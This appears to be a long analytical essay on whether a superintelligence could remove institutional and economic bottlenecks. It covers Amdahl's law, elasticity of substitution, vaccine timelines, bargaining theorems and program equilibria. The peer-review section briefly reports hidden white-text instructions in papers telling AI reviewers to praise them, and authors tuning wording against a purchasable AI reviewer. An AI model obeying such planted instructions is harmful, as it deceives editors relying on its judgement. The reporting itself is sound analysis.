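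The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who admires the article, thinks its argument applies only to current kinds of AI. Hartzog and Silbey say that AI is confined to the past, because it can draw only on its data, and that it can't take intellectual risks. A superintelligence, by definition, would be better than people at nearly all such work. But their points about reasons and lost skills would still apply, since a city could depend on an excellent machine as completely as on a poor one.

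### Could AI do the checking as well?

If AI raised the reviewers' capacity from 100 papers a week to 200, they could handle the 150 that arrive each week and clear the backlog of 2,600 in another year. But AI might also help authors write more papers. If submissions rose to 300 a week, the backlog would grow by 100 a week, twice as fast as before. Better AI ends the overload only where it speeds up checking more than it speeds up writing.

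Checking takes the least work when a test can settle the matter. In September 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the curl team a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools. The list led to roughly 50 repairs and impressed Stenberg, who had complained bitterly about AI reports. Rogers knew enough to use the tools well, but a project could also require every report to include a demonstration of the flaw, which a computer would run before anyone read the report. Mathematicians can similarly write a proof in a formal language so that a program can check each step.

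AI has also made some checking cheaper where there is no definite answer. The British government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. According to the government, this took about two hours and cost £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the result. The tool grouped the responses by theme but could not detect whether real people had sent them, so it would have sorted large numbers of fake responses just as efficiently.

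Employers can replace the worthless letter with an interview that costs very little. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. An AI system interviewed some applicants and human recruiters interviewed the rest, but recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. AI seems to have restored some of the information it took out of written applications. The result may not last if applicants start using AI to answer the interview questions.

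Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI to look for errors in scientific papers, and have worked on tests for systems that try to reproduce published results. They doubt that AI will be used to find errors on a useful scale unless journals and funders start rewarding people for finding them.

An automated examiner also gives people something new to deceive. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper, some in white text on a white background. A better system would ignore these instructions. But if a journal used an AI reviewer that anyone could buy, authors could run their paper through it hundreds of times and keep changing the wording until it passed. The editor could then learn little from the reviewer's approval, as with the strong letter.

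Institutions could go further and let AI make the decisions, though formal rules prevent some of this. Curl and colleagues think the US Constitution probably requires federal judges to be human. They also object that AI systems still invent facts and that private companies would gain influence over the courts. They describe their wish for human involvement as a value judgement, so they don't expect evidence about accuracy to settle the question.

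People under pressure delegate without permission. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference held in 2026. The company has an interest in a high estimate, but even half that share would mean thousands of reviews. Courts delegated similarly before AI existed. When debt cases overwhelmed American state courts, some passed them to assistants or ran what Curl and colleagues call "judgeless courtrooms", with lax standards of evidence.

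Requiring a human signature doesn't prevent this. An official who signs 480 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has one minute for each and is probably approving them unread. The official is still formally responsible, though the system makes nearly all the decisions. Properly checking a random sample would catch more mistakes, provided the institution still employed people able to do it.

A superintelligence would weaken some of the objections. It might invent fewer facts than a tired judge and explain a sentence more fully. Nobody could be sure that its stated reasons were its real ones, but that is true of judges as well. Accuracy alone doesn't settle the remaining objections, which concern who is accountable for a decision and whether the people bound by it accept it.

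One compromise, suggested by Curl and colleagues, is to offer AI arbitration as an option alongside the courts, so that someone facing a small debt claim could get a quick decision and someone facing a serious one could insist on a judge. They warn that companies might write the AI option into contracts that customers can't negotiate, as many already do with ordinary arbitration.

The utility could similarly have an AI system answer the contractor's routine objections within minutes and pass the difficult ones to an engineer. The contractor would then have a reason to make every objection look difficult.

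## How much faster a process gets when only the thinking speeds up

A city's new waterworks might take ten years. Engineers, lawyers and planners spend four of those years thinking, which here includes surveying, designing and drafting. Digging, public hearings and testing the plant through wet and dry seasons take the other six. If a superintelligence did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take six years.

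Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the same point about computers in 1967. Amdahl's law says that if a share *p* of the time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. For the waterworks, *p* is 0.4.

| Thinking becomes faster by a factor of | Project takes | Whole project becomes faster by a factor of |
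|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 years | 1.25 |
| 10 | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| 100 | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| No limit | 6 years | 1.67 |

A thinker ten times as fast saves 3.6 of the four years, so an even faster one can save at most another 0.4 years. The maximum speedup depends heavily on how much of the process is thinking. If thinking took 95% of the time, the whole process could become up to 20 times faster. Thinking probably takes close to that share of the time in proving a theorem, but it doesn't in building a waterworks.

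The law assumes that the steps follow one another and that the faster thinker doesn't change the slow ones. A good planner could order the pipes during the hearings. A better design might also need one season of tests instead of three, because engineers test partly to catch mistakes they couldn't foresee. And a superintelligence could plan a hundred waterworks at once, though each would still take six years.

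Better thinking can therefore do more than faster thinking. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) divide research into finding questions, having ideas, designing experiments and testing. They calculate a team's total productivity by multiplying its productivity at each stage, so a team that becomes twice as good at design produces twice as much, even if its tests are no faster. Multiplying makes sense when better designs make each test more valuable. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better designs raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, though each drug would still have to go through its trials. But if AI only produced more designs than anyone could test, the extra ones would have to wait to be tested.

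### A vaccine designed in two days

The Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of how much the slow steps matter. Scientists released the virus's genome around 11 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
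| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and emergency authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

An instant design would have saved two of the 342 days. That figure understates what thinking contributed, because researchers had already spent years learning how to deliver genetic instructions to cells and how to stabilise the relevant protein in related viruses. A superintelligence ten years earlier might have sped up that work, but by January 2020 most of it was done.

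The slow part also became much shorter than usual. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record, took about four years. In 2020, governments paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the companies overlapped stages they would normally have run one after another. For emergency authorisation, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, but required at least six months for a full licence. Moderna did not get its full licence until January 2022.

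Money and authority made these changes possible, and the emergency made people willing to use both. An AI adviser could have suggested which stages to overlap, but it couldn't have spent the government's money or accepted less follow-up on the regulator's behalf.

Other delays came from biology. The two doses had to be four weeks apart, and the large trial couldn't show whether the vaccine worked until enough of its 30,000 participants had caught the disease. Moderna's first results, in November, were based on 95 infections, 90 of them among people who had received a placebo. Even this wait was partly a choice, since researchers could have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers. Some scientists proposed this in March 2020, but the first such study of the virus began in Britain a year later, when vaccines were already in use.

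Calling many of the slow steps "fixed" is therefore misleading. People shortened them by years in 2020, but only because institutions agreed to it.

### How well intelligence replaces the slow inputs

Amdahl's law treats each step as either thinking or something else. Economists use a more general formula, which allows one input to replace another to some degree:

*Y* = (*aI*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*S*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

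*Y* is output, *I* is intelligence and *S* is the slow inputs, such as experiments, construction and hearings. The weight *a* measures how much intelligence matters at the start. *r* measures how easily intelligence can replace the slow inputs, and is at most 1. Economists usually quote the "elasticity of substitution", 1/(1 − *r*), instead of *r*.

In the table, *a* is 0.5 and *S* stays at 1, so output is 1 when *I* is 1. The formula is undefined at *r* = 0, so the *r* = 0 row gives its limit, which is the square root of *I*.

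| *r* | Elasticity | Output if *I* = 10 | Output if *I* = 100 | Output if *I* has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.33 | 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

With *r* = −1, infinite intelligence only doubles output. With *r* = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in intelligence multiplies output about thirty times. Amdahl's law is the case where *r* = −1 and *a* is the share of time spent thinking. So people who expect AI to transform everything and people who expect bottlenecks to hold it back could agree about how intelligent the machines will be and still disagree about *r*.

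The value of *r* varies between processes. It is fairly high for wind-tunnel testing, because computer simulations can replace many of the tests. It is very low for a hearing at which residents have a legal right to speak, because engineering skill cannot replace their testimony. The value may also change over time as people find ways to do without a slow input.

A negative *r* also makes sabotage effective. With *r* = −1, ten times as much intelligence raises output from 1 to 1.8, while cutting the slow inputs to a tenth instead lowers it from 1 to 0.18. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that the bottlenecks that delay the benefits of AI may make its dangers arrive sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain.

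### The evidence for weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the slow inputs "weak links". Today's desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer calculates very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) explored the idea with a model in which bottlenecks could restrain growth, though growth could still explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a richer version of the model to American data. They divide production into tasks that people or machines can do, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

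Jones and Tonetti have two main reasons for such a low number. First, studies of how easily machines replace labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those studies also capture firms handing whole tasks over to machines. Second, they point out that the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so many more of them that the share would have risen.

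Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of the economy, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only about 18%. The result is sensitive to the elasticity, though. At 0.5 output would rise by 50%, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

"Nothing else changed" is also a large assumption. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic". But it suggests that a low elasticity limits growth much less when businesses keep automating more tasks.

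Their simulations of the future assume that more tasks are automated over time. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in slides Jones presented in May 2026. In this faster scenario, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the date marks where the model stops being useful.

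Critics think even the fast scenario is too slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, notes that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks by one general process, whereas real companies would direct research at whatever was holding them up, because that would be most profitable. This is a good point, but companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical figures already include their efforts. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes such efforts more successful than they used to be. The reply argues that AI may well do so by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, in which case numbers fitted to past decades would be a poor guide.

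Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further, arguing that the elasticity will stop mattering once robots can do the remaining human tasks, which he expects around 2030. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The claim about elasticity follows from Jones and Tonetti's own model, in which growth explodes when machines take over the last tasks. The 2030 date is much less secure because it relies on AI's rapid progress in tests of cognitive work and on his belief that physical work will follow the same pattern. He also expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain.

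Machines might take over the last tasks slowly, even if they eventually do everything. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn tasks from data, and finds that the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. Under one such law, people would do 10% of tasks after 10 years, 5% after 20 and 2.5% after 40, so each halving would take twice as long as the last. Cost could also delay automation. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that training an AI system for a particular task has a fixed cost, so automation pays off sooner where the task is done on a large scale. A national utility might automate a job that a small town's waterworks would leave to its one technician.

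Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. In their model, people keep a task because machines are worse at it or cost more. A council, however, keeps its vote on the water charge because the law gives it the vote. Better machines don't change this, so legal weak links could outlast all the technical ones. They could also disappear quickly if legislators delegated the decision.

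### Much more code and slightly more software

Software development should suit AI unusually well, because programmers work entirely on computers, the work involves no physical construction, and most projects need no licence. According to MIT Sloan, developers now report doing in minutes what used to take a whole day.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work under the developer's supervision; and agents that work on their own.

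| Output | Increase after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing it. Agents that work alone can't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues count their effect on releases as zero. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140% and releases by 30%, so the gap is still large.

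Some developers may have adopted AI just when they were becoming busier anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the AI agents did. But in an earlier randomised trial that they cite, from 2025, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI agents.

They explain the pattern by applying a version of the substitution formula at each stage from a line of code to a finished release. An elasticity of 0.25 fits the autocomplete data best, which is even lower than Jones and Tonetti's figure. They describe this as suggestive, since the model is very simple. With their fitted numbers, unlimited code would increase the number of files changed, the next stage, by only about 59%.

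Autocomplete stayed within that limit, with 228% more lines of code and 51% more files changed. Supervised agents exceeded it, increasing the number of files changed by 187%, because they also find the right files, edit them and run tests. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as AI takes over more stages. The gains from one supervised agent, Claude Code, also rose sharply when its maker released a stronger model. So the low elasticity applies when AI does one stage, and is much weaker evidence about AI that can do most of them.

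Users are another bottleneck. More new apps are appearing in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, yet people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to discover the good ones. A superintelligence could presumably write better apps, but people would still have limited time to use them.

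### Why the world looks much the same

In a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith asks why such capable AI has changed daily life and the economy so little. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, and Smith thinks that superintelligence, or whatever one calls it, "is certainly here". But people still commute, sit at computers and get paid. American productivity growth is decent but not remarkable, and long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than ten years ago.

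Smith discusses two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where further work hardly changes the ball once it is nearly round. In the formula, Teslo thinks *S* limits output, while Chollet doubts that *I* can rise very far.

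Smith accepts that Chollet could be right but still expects large gains, for reasons that don't require AI to be much cleverer than people. Companies can add data centres and robots faster than the human population can grow. AI might also find patterns too complicated for any human to understand, perhaps even in economics and politics.

His other reason bears more directly on experience, one of the slow inputs. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how the company does it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among the staff. Smith suggests that AI could learn such tricks from sensors and recordings of people at work, then propose improvements. If that works, AI could partly supply experience, and a struggling water utility could learn the habits of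 a good one in months instead of decades. Each proposed improvement would still need a trial in a real plant, and the staff would have to agree to the recording.

The puzzle may also be smaller than Smith suggests. By "superintelligence" he means today's AI, which no one has shown to outperform whole organisations at nearly all cognitive work. Its modest effects are therefore weak evidence about a system that could. And delays are normal when a technology is new. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that a change over 30 years instead of five can be just as large in the end.

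The trouble with this reply is that a delay looks the same as a permanent limit while it lasts. In their slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always do 3% of them. The two futures are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, but the first ends in explosive growth and the second in growth of about 0.5% a year.

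## Which coordination failures greater intelligence could remove

A council that withholds its consent can delay a waterworks for longer than any construction problem. Whether a superintelligence could shorten the delay, and how, depends on the council's reasons. The council may have misjudged the plan, or it may understand the plan perfectly and be holding out for more money. Economists and political scientists study such failures by working out which agreements would break down even among people who never made a mistake in reasoning. Their results are useful here because a superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes than people do.

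### Mistakes and missed signals

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever the fighting would decide. Suppose two states are arguing over $100, and a war would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both feel certain of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both $80.

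Both sides can feel certain of winning because battles are complicated and their analysts read the same facts differently. Fearon calls this bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to reason, and sets it aside because he wants explanations that would hold even for perfect reasoners. Greater intelligence should remove most of this kind of failure, because two very good forecasters with the same facts should reach roughly the same odds. Fearon suggests that bounded rationality may explain more disagreements about military strength than secret information does. He knows of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness in a crisis as a sign that their own side was more likely to lose.

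Early research on lawsuits explained costly trials in the same way. If a contractor and a city both expect to win in court, they won't settle. A forecast they both believed could let them avoid the trial.

Another kind of coordination failure is the stag hunt, in which everyone is willing to act if the others will. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two or three states would stay stuck in one, because they could talk to each other. Thousands of households can't all do that, but software could collect promises of the form "we'll pay if 60% of the others do" and announce when enough households have made them.

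### Secrets worth keeping

Suppose a city's water utility needs a farmer's field for a treatment plant. The farmer knows the lowest price he would accept, and the utility knows the highest price it would pay. Each knows only that the other's figure is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 million.

A farmer selling a field and a utility that wants to buy it agree that each will name a price, and that if the utility's price is higher, the field will sell for the midpoint. If the field is worth $400,000 to the farmer and $600,000 to the utility, honest bids would lead to a sale at $500,000. But the farmer can gain by asking for more than his true figure, and the utility by offering less. When both misstate their figures by the amount that serves them best, the farmer asks for about $517,000 and the utility offers about $483,000, so there is no sale, although both would have gained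 from one.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, as they do here, no procedure can ensure a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does. This holds as long as both sides are free to walk away, both say whatever serves them best, and no outsider adds money.

The proof covers even procedures that nobody has thought of yet, because it is enough to examine those in which both sides tell the truth. Any form of bargaining could be handed to a mediator who asks each side for its true figure and then bluffs for that side exactly as it would have done. Neither side has a reason to lie to this mediator, and the result is the same as before.

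However, getting them to tell the truth costs money. One way is to pay the farmer the utility's figure and charge the utility the farmer's figure, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. In the example, the farmer would receive $600,000 and the utility would pay $400,000, so somebody else would have to provide the missing $200,000, which is the entire gain from the sale. Over all possible pairs of figures, the shortfall averages about $167,000, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

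| Rule for the sale | When the field changes hands | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, which needs the subsidy | Whenever it is worth more to the utility | $166,667 (1/6 of a million) | 100% |
| Best workable procedure | When it is worth at least $250,000 more to the utility | $140,625 (9/64) | 84% |
| Fixed price of $500,000 | When the farmer's figure is below the price and the utility's is above it | $125,000 (1/8) | 75% |
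| Sale through a broker who maximises his own profit | When it is worth at least $500,000 more to the utility | $83,333 (1/12) | 50% |

The best workable procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only 16% of the gains. A simple rule that sets the price halfway between the two bids already achieves this, provided both sides bid as well as they can. Under these conditions a superintelligent mediator could not do better, and even a price fixed in advance captures three-quarters of the gains.

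The broker's result matters for proposals, such as Krier's, in which software arranges bargains between people. If people could make these deals only through one company's system, the company would make the most money by blocking three-quarters of the worthwhile ones.

In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Crawford (2015) replaced the perfect reasoners with traders who think only a few steps ahead. Under certain conditions, the analysis of the best procedures carries over with one change. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (2000) studied a class of similar bargaining problems and found that even the most efficient procedure is biased towards leaving things as they are.

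A superintelligence could still help by giving each side a better estimate of the other's figure. If estimates showed that the field was worth $300,000 to $500,000 to the farmer and $600,000 to $800,000 to the utility, the ranges would no longer overlap, and a price of $550,000 would always work. Estimates that left some overlap would help too. If both sides knew that both figures lay between $450,000 and $550,000, with every value equally likely, the best procedure would still lose 16% of the gains, but the average loss in dollars would be a tenth as large.

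Proof of the farmer's figure would help more than an estimate. Suppose a system that both sides trust could inspect his accounts and certify the figure. Farmers with the highest figures would ask for certificates, since these would help them get a better price. The utility would infer that farmers without certificates had lower figures, which would give those with the next-highest figures a reason to get certified too, and the same reasoning would then apply to farmers with lower figures. But the system couldn't learn from accounts how much a family cares about land it has farmed for a century.

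In diplomacy, a plain statement often reveals little because a bluffer would say the same thing. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders had already predicted some "blustering" from St Petersburg. Fearon points out that a state can make its threats credible by doing something a bluffer might be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, but this can bring war closer.

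Some secrets also lose their value when others learn them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan was willing to compromise and might have gained by convincing Russia that it was overconfident, but doing so would have revealed Japan's plan of attack. An AI inspector might solve this problem if both states let it read their plans, had it report only the odds and then erased it. Each state would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

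Other ways past the theorem depend less on intelligence. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to each side however much money it has. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that trade can be fully efficient without this assumption, for example if both sides are sufficiently averse to risk. The paper also cites research showing that trade becomes nearly efficient as buyers and sellers multiply. A utility that could build on any of fifty fields is therefore in a much better position than one that needs this field.

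A government can also take away the farmer's right to refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier result that efficient procedures without a subsidy exist if some people can be left worse off than if they had never taken part. Compulsory purchase uses this possibility to get the plant built, and overriding the farmer takes legal authority.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some agreements fail even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Fear of retaliation often keeps people honest when they deal with each other repeatedly, but it doesn't work here because the gunslinger who is shot can't retaliate.

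Fearon uses the same reasoning to explain why a declining state may attack a rising one. In a simplified version of his model, two states share revenue of $100 million a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take all the remaining revenue. A war costs each side $100 million. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning today but only 20% from next year on.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of $1,000 million minus the $100 million cost of fighting, or $600 million. Both states would do better if they agreed that the declining state gets $65 million every year. It would then receive $650 million in all, and the rising state would receive $350 million instead of the $200 million it could expect from a war.

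But next year the rising state can go back on the deal. It then needs to offer the declining state only what that state could expect to win by fighting, which is 20% of $900 million, minus $100 million, or $80 million for the remaining nine years. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's revenue first, the declining state ends up with $180 million, so it attacks now.

Both sides can already foresee this, so seeing it more clearly doesn't help. They need someone to hold the rising state to its promise, or a way for that state to give up some of its new strength. A singleton could enforce promises between states throughout the world, but nobody could make it keep its own.

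Disputes over things that can't be split may belong here too. Two princes who claim the same throne could draw lots for it, but the loser might fight anyway. Powell (2006) argues that such indivisible issues are really commitment problems. A race to build a superintelligence could also create a commitment problem, since a state that expects its rival to become overwhelmingly strong has a reason to strike first. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of such a war.

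The same problem arises within a country because, as Krier concedes, no higher authority can make a government keep its word. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses this in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002) to explain why societies keep bad institutions. Coase's reasoning about polluters and their neighbours suggests that societies would replace them, because the people who gain from a worthwhile reform could pay the losers to accept it.

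Suppose that reforming a water ministry would be worth $100 million to the public and would cost the incumbents who control it $30 million. The public promises them $40 million. If the public keeps its word, it ends up $60 million better off and the incumbents $10 million better off. But the reform takes away the incumbents' power, and the public can then save $40 million by not paying. The incumbents foresee this and block the reform. They could offer to keep their power and run the ministry better, but nobody could hold them to that promise either.

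Paying in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the incumbents could take the money and still block the reform. Dividing the reform into four steps, with a payment of $10 million after each, would give the public a reason to pay for the early steps so that the later ones follow. But the public would have no reason to pay after the last step. If the incumbents realise this, as cleverer negotiators might do sooner, they won't take that step. The public then has no reason to pay for the third step, and the same reasoning can rule out the earlier ones.

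Acemoglu thinks reputation can partly replace enforceable contracts when rulers and citizens keep dealing with each other. A foreign bank could also hold the $40 million until the reform was complete. AI could make it easy to check that the incumbents had kept their promises, but the arrangement would work only if neither side could force the bank to break the deal.

Bad institutions might also persist because leaders believe in them, in which case good advice could help a great deal. Acemoglu argues that conflicting interests matter more. Where European colonists settled in large numbers, they protected property rights for many people. Where malaria and yellow fever kept them from settling, they often built regimes for extracting slaves, minerals or taxes. Britain ran colonies of both kinds, so ignorance of better institutions is a poor explanation for the difference. Acemoglu cites an estimate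 that raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could eventually increase its income as much as sevenfold.

Other economists have disputed the settler mortality data behind that estimate. Colonial rule is also an extreme case, because the rulers had little stake in the welfare of the people they governed. Mistaken beliefs may explain more of the bad institutions in a self-governing city than in a colony.

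### Programs that read each other's code

AI might offer a new way to make promises believable. A council could hand its decision to a program and let its neighbours read the code, since they can't see the council's intentions directly.

The four towns' problem is a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for two players. Suppose each town submits a program that decides whether the town cleans up, and each program can read the other three before it acts. All four towns submit the same program, which has its town clean up only if the other three programs are identical to it. Each town then gains 6. If one town submits a different program, the other three towns don't clean up, and that town gets 0 at best. So no town can gain by changing its program, even though they play only once and nobody can impose a fine.

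Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its fuller formal treatment to Tennenholtz in 2004. The AI players in the public-goods experiments could not inspect one another in this way, so their selfishness doesn't show that such programs would fail.

Tennenholtz's equilibria require identical programs, so one extra space in the code could end the cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the other players' programs to see what those players would do. These are more robust, but the paper shows that they can't achieve everything Tennenholtz's programs can unless they share a source of random numbers.

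In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead base cooperation on mathematical proof. In a simple version, a program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, each needs a proof about the other, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both can find one. Roughly, by this theorem, anyone who can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making it true. By Löb's theorem it is therefore provable, so both cooperate. The programs need not be identical, and neither will cooperate with a program that won't cooperate in return.

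These schemes all work only if the code shown is the code that runs. A town could show its neighbours the cooperative program and run a different one, or its council could overrule the program once the neighbours had started building. Even a perfect reader of the code couldn't detect either from the code alone. The towns would need tamper-proof hardware, or a computer centre that all four trusted to run the programs and that controlled the money for the plants, and they would then have built something very like the river board.

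Another difficulty is that the behaviour of modern AI models depends on billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Researchers can easily check that two copies of a model are identical, but nobody can yet prove in general how the model will behave.

The towns would also have to choose among many possible agreements. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that programs can support any outcome in which every player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Those outcomes include some very unequal bargains and the present state of the river.

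### Values that conflict

A city can fail to agree even if everyone is honest and keeps every promise. Suppose three districts of equal size each rank three uses of the water budget.

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Repair the old pipes | Extend the pipes to a slum | Lower the water charge |
| Riverside | Extend the pipes to a slum | Lower the water charge | Repair the old pipes |
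| Old Town | Lower the water charge | Repair the old pipes | Extend the pipes to a slum |

Of the three districts, two prefer repairs to the extension, two prefer the extension to a lower charge, and two prefer a lower charge to repairs. Whatever the city does, a majority would prefer something else. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the city first votes between the extension and a lower charge, the extension wins and then loses to repairs. A superintelligence that set the agenda could get any of the three results even if it counted every vote correctly.

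The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking for the group, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
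- No single person's preferences always prevail.

A more intelligent system for counting votes can't change this, because any rule it used would break at least one condition. But Arrow's theorem covers rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and many real disagreements are simpler. If the only question is how high to set the water charge, and each voter prefers charges closer to a personal ideal, majority voting settles on the ideal of the voter in the middle. An adviser who showed people that they disagreed about only one quantity could make a decision possible without changing anyone's aims.

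Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. A city could ask for scores instead, so that a family without a tap would count for more than someone slightly annoyed by a bill, but people could then exaggerate. An AI system that knew people very well might detect some of the exaggeration. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight one person's feelings deserve compared with another's, which is a moral question.

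If three districts disagree about how to bring water to a slum, a superintelligence could probably help most by adding an option, such as a cheaper way to lay pipes. If all three ranked the new plan first, almost any voting rule would choose it. But no plan to supply the slum could be every district's first choice if one district wants to keep the residents from getting water.

### How much the theorems prove

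None of these results shows that a superintelligence couldn't get a city its water. The theorems describe limits on what people can achieve under stated rules, and people can change the rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also doesn't prove that bargaining is hopeless, since traders in the standard example can still achieve most of the gains from trade.

Changing the rules usually requires consent under the old ones, so incumbents who block a reform because no court will enforce the payment promised to them may also block the creation of such a court. But some societies have overcome this problem. Acemoglu cites research that interprets the rise of the English Parliament in the seventeenth century as a commitment to low taxes, and the introduction of democracy as a commitment by rich elites to share their wealth. On this reading, powerful people accepted limits on their power because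 nobody would have believed their promises otherwise.

The theorems show that agreements can fail even among perfect reasoners, which supports the magic objection's claim that greater intelligence doesn't by itself change anyone's interests or authority. They also show that a good workaround reply should name the condition a superintelligence would remove and explain how it would do so.

| Failure | What greater intelligence could change | What it would leave | What else could help |
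|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about facts or odds | It could correct most of them | Errors that someone profits from spreading | Open records |
| Everyone waits for the others | It could collect conditional promises and announce when there are enough | Little, if people believe the announcement | A public deadline |
| Private information | It could narrow the estimates and check documents cheaply | Secrets that nobody can verify | A subsidy, more buyers and sellers, or compulsory purchase |
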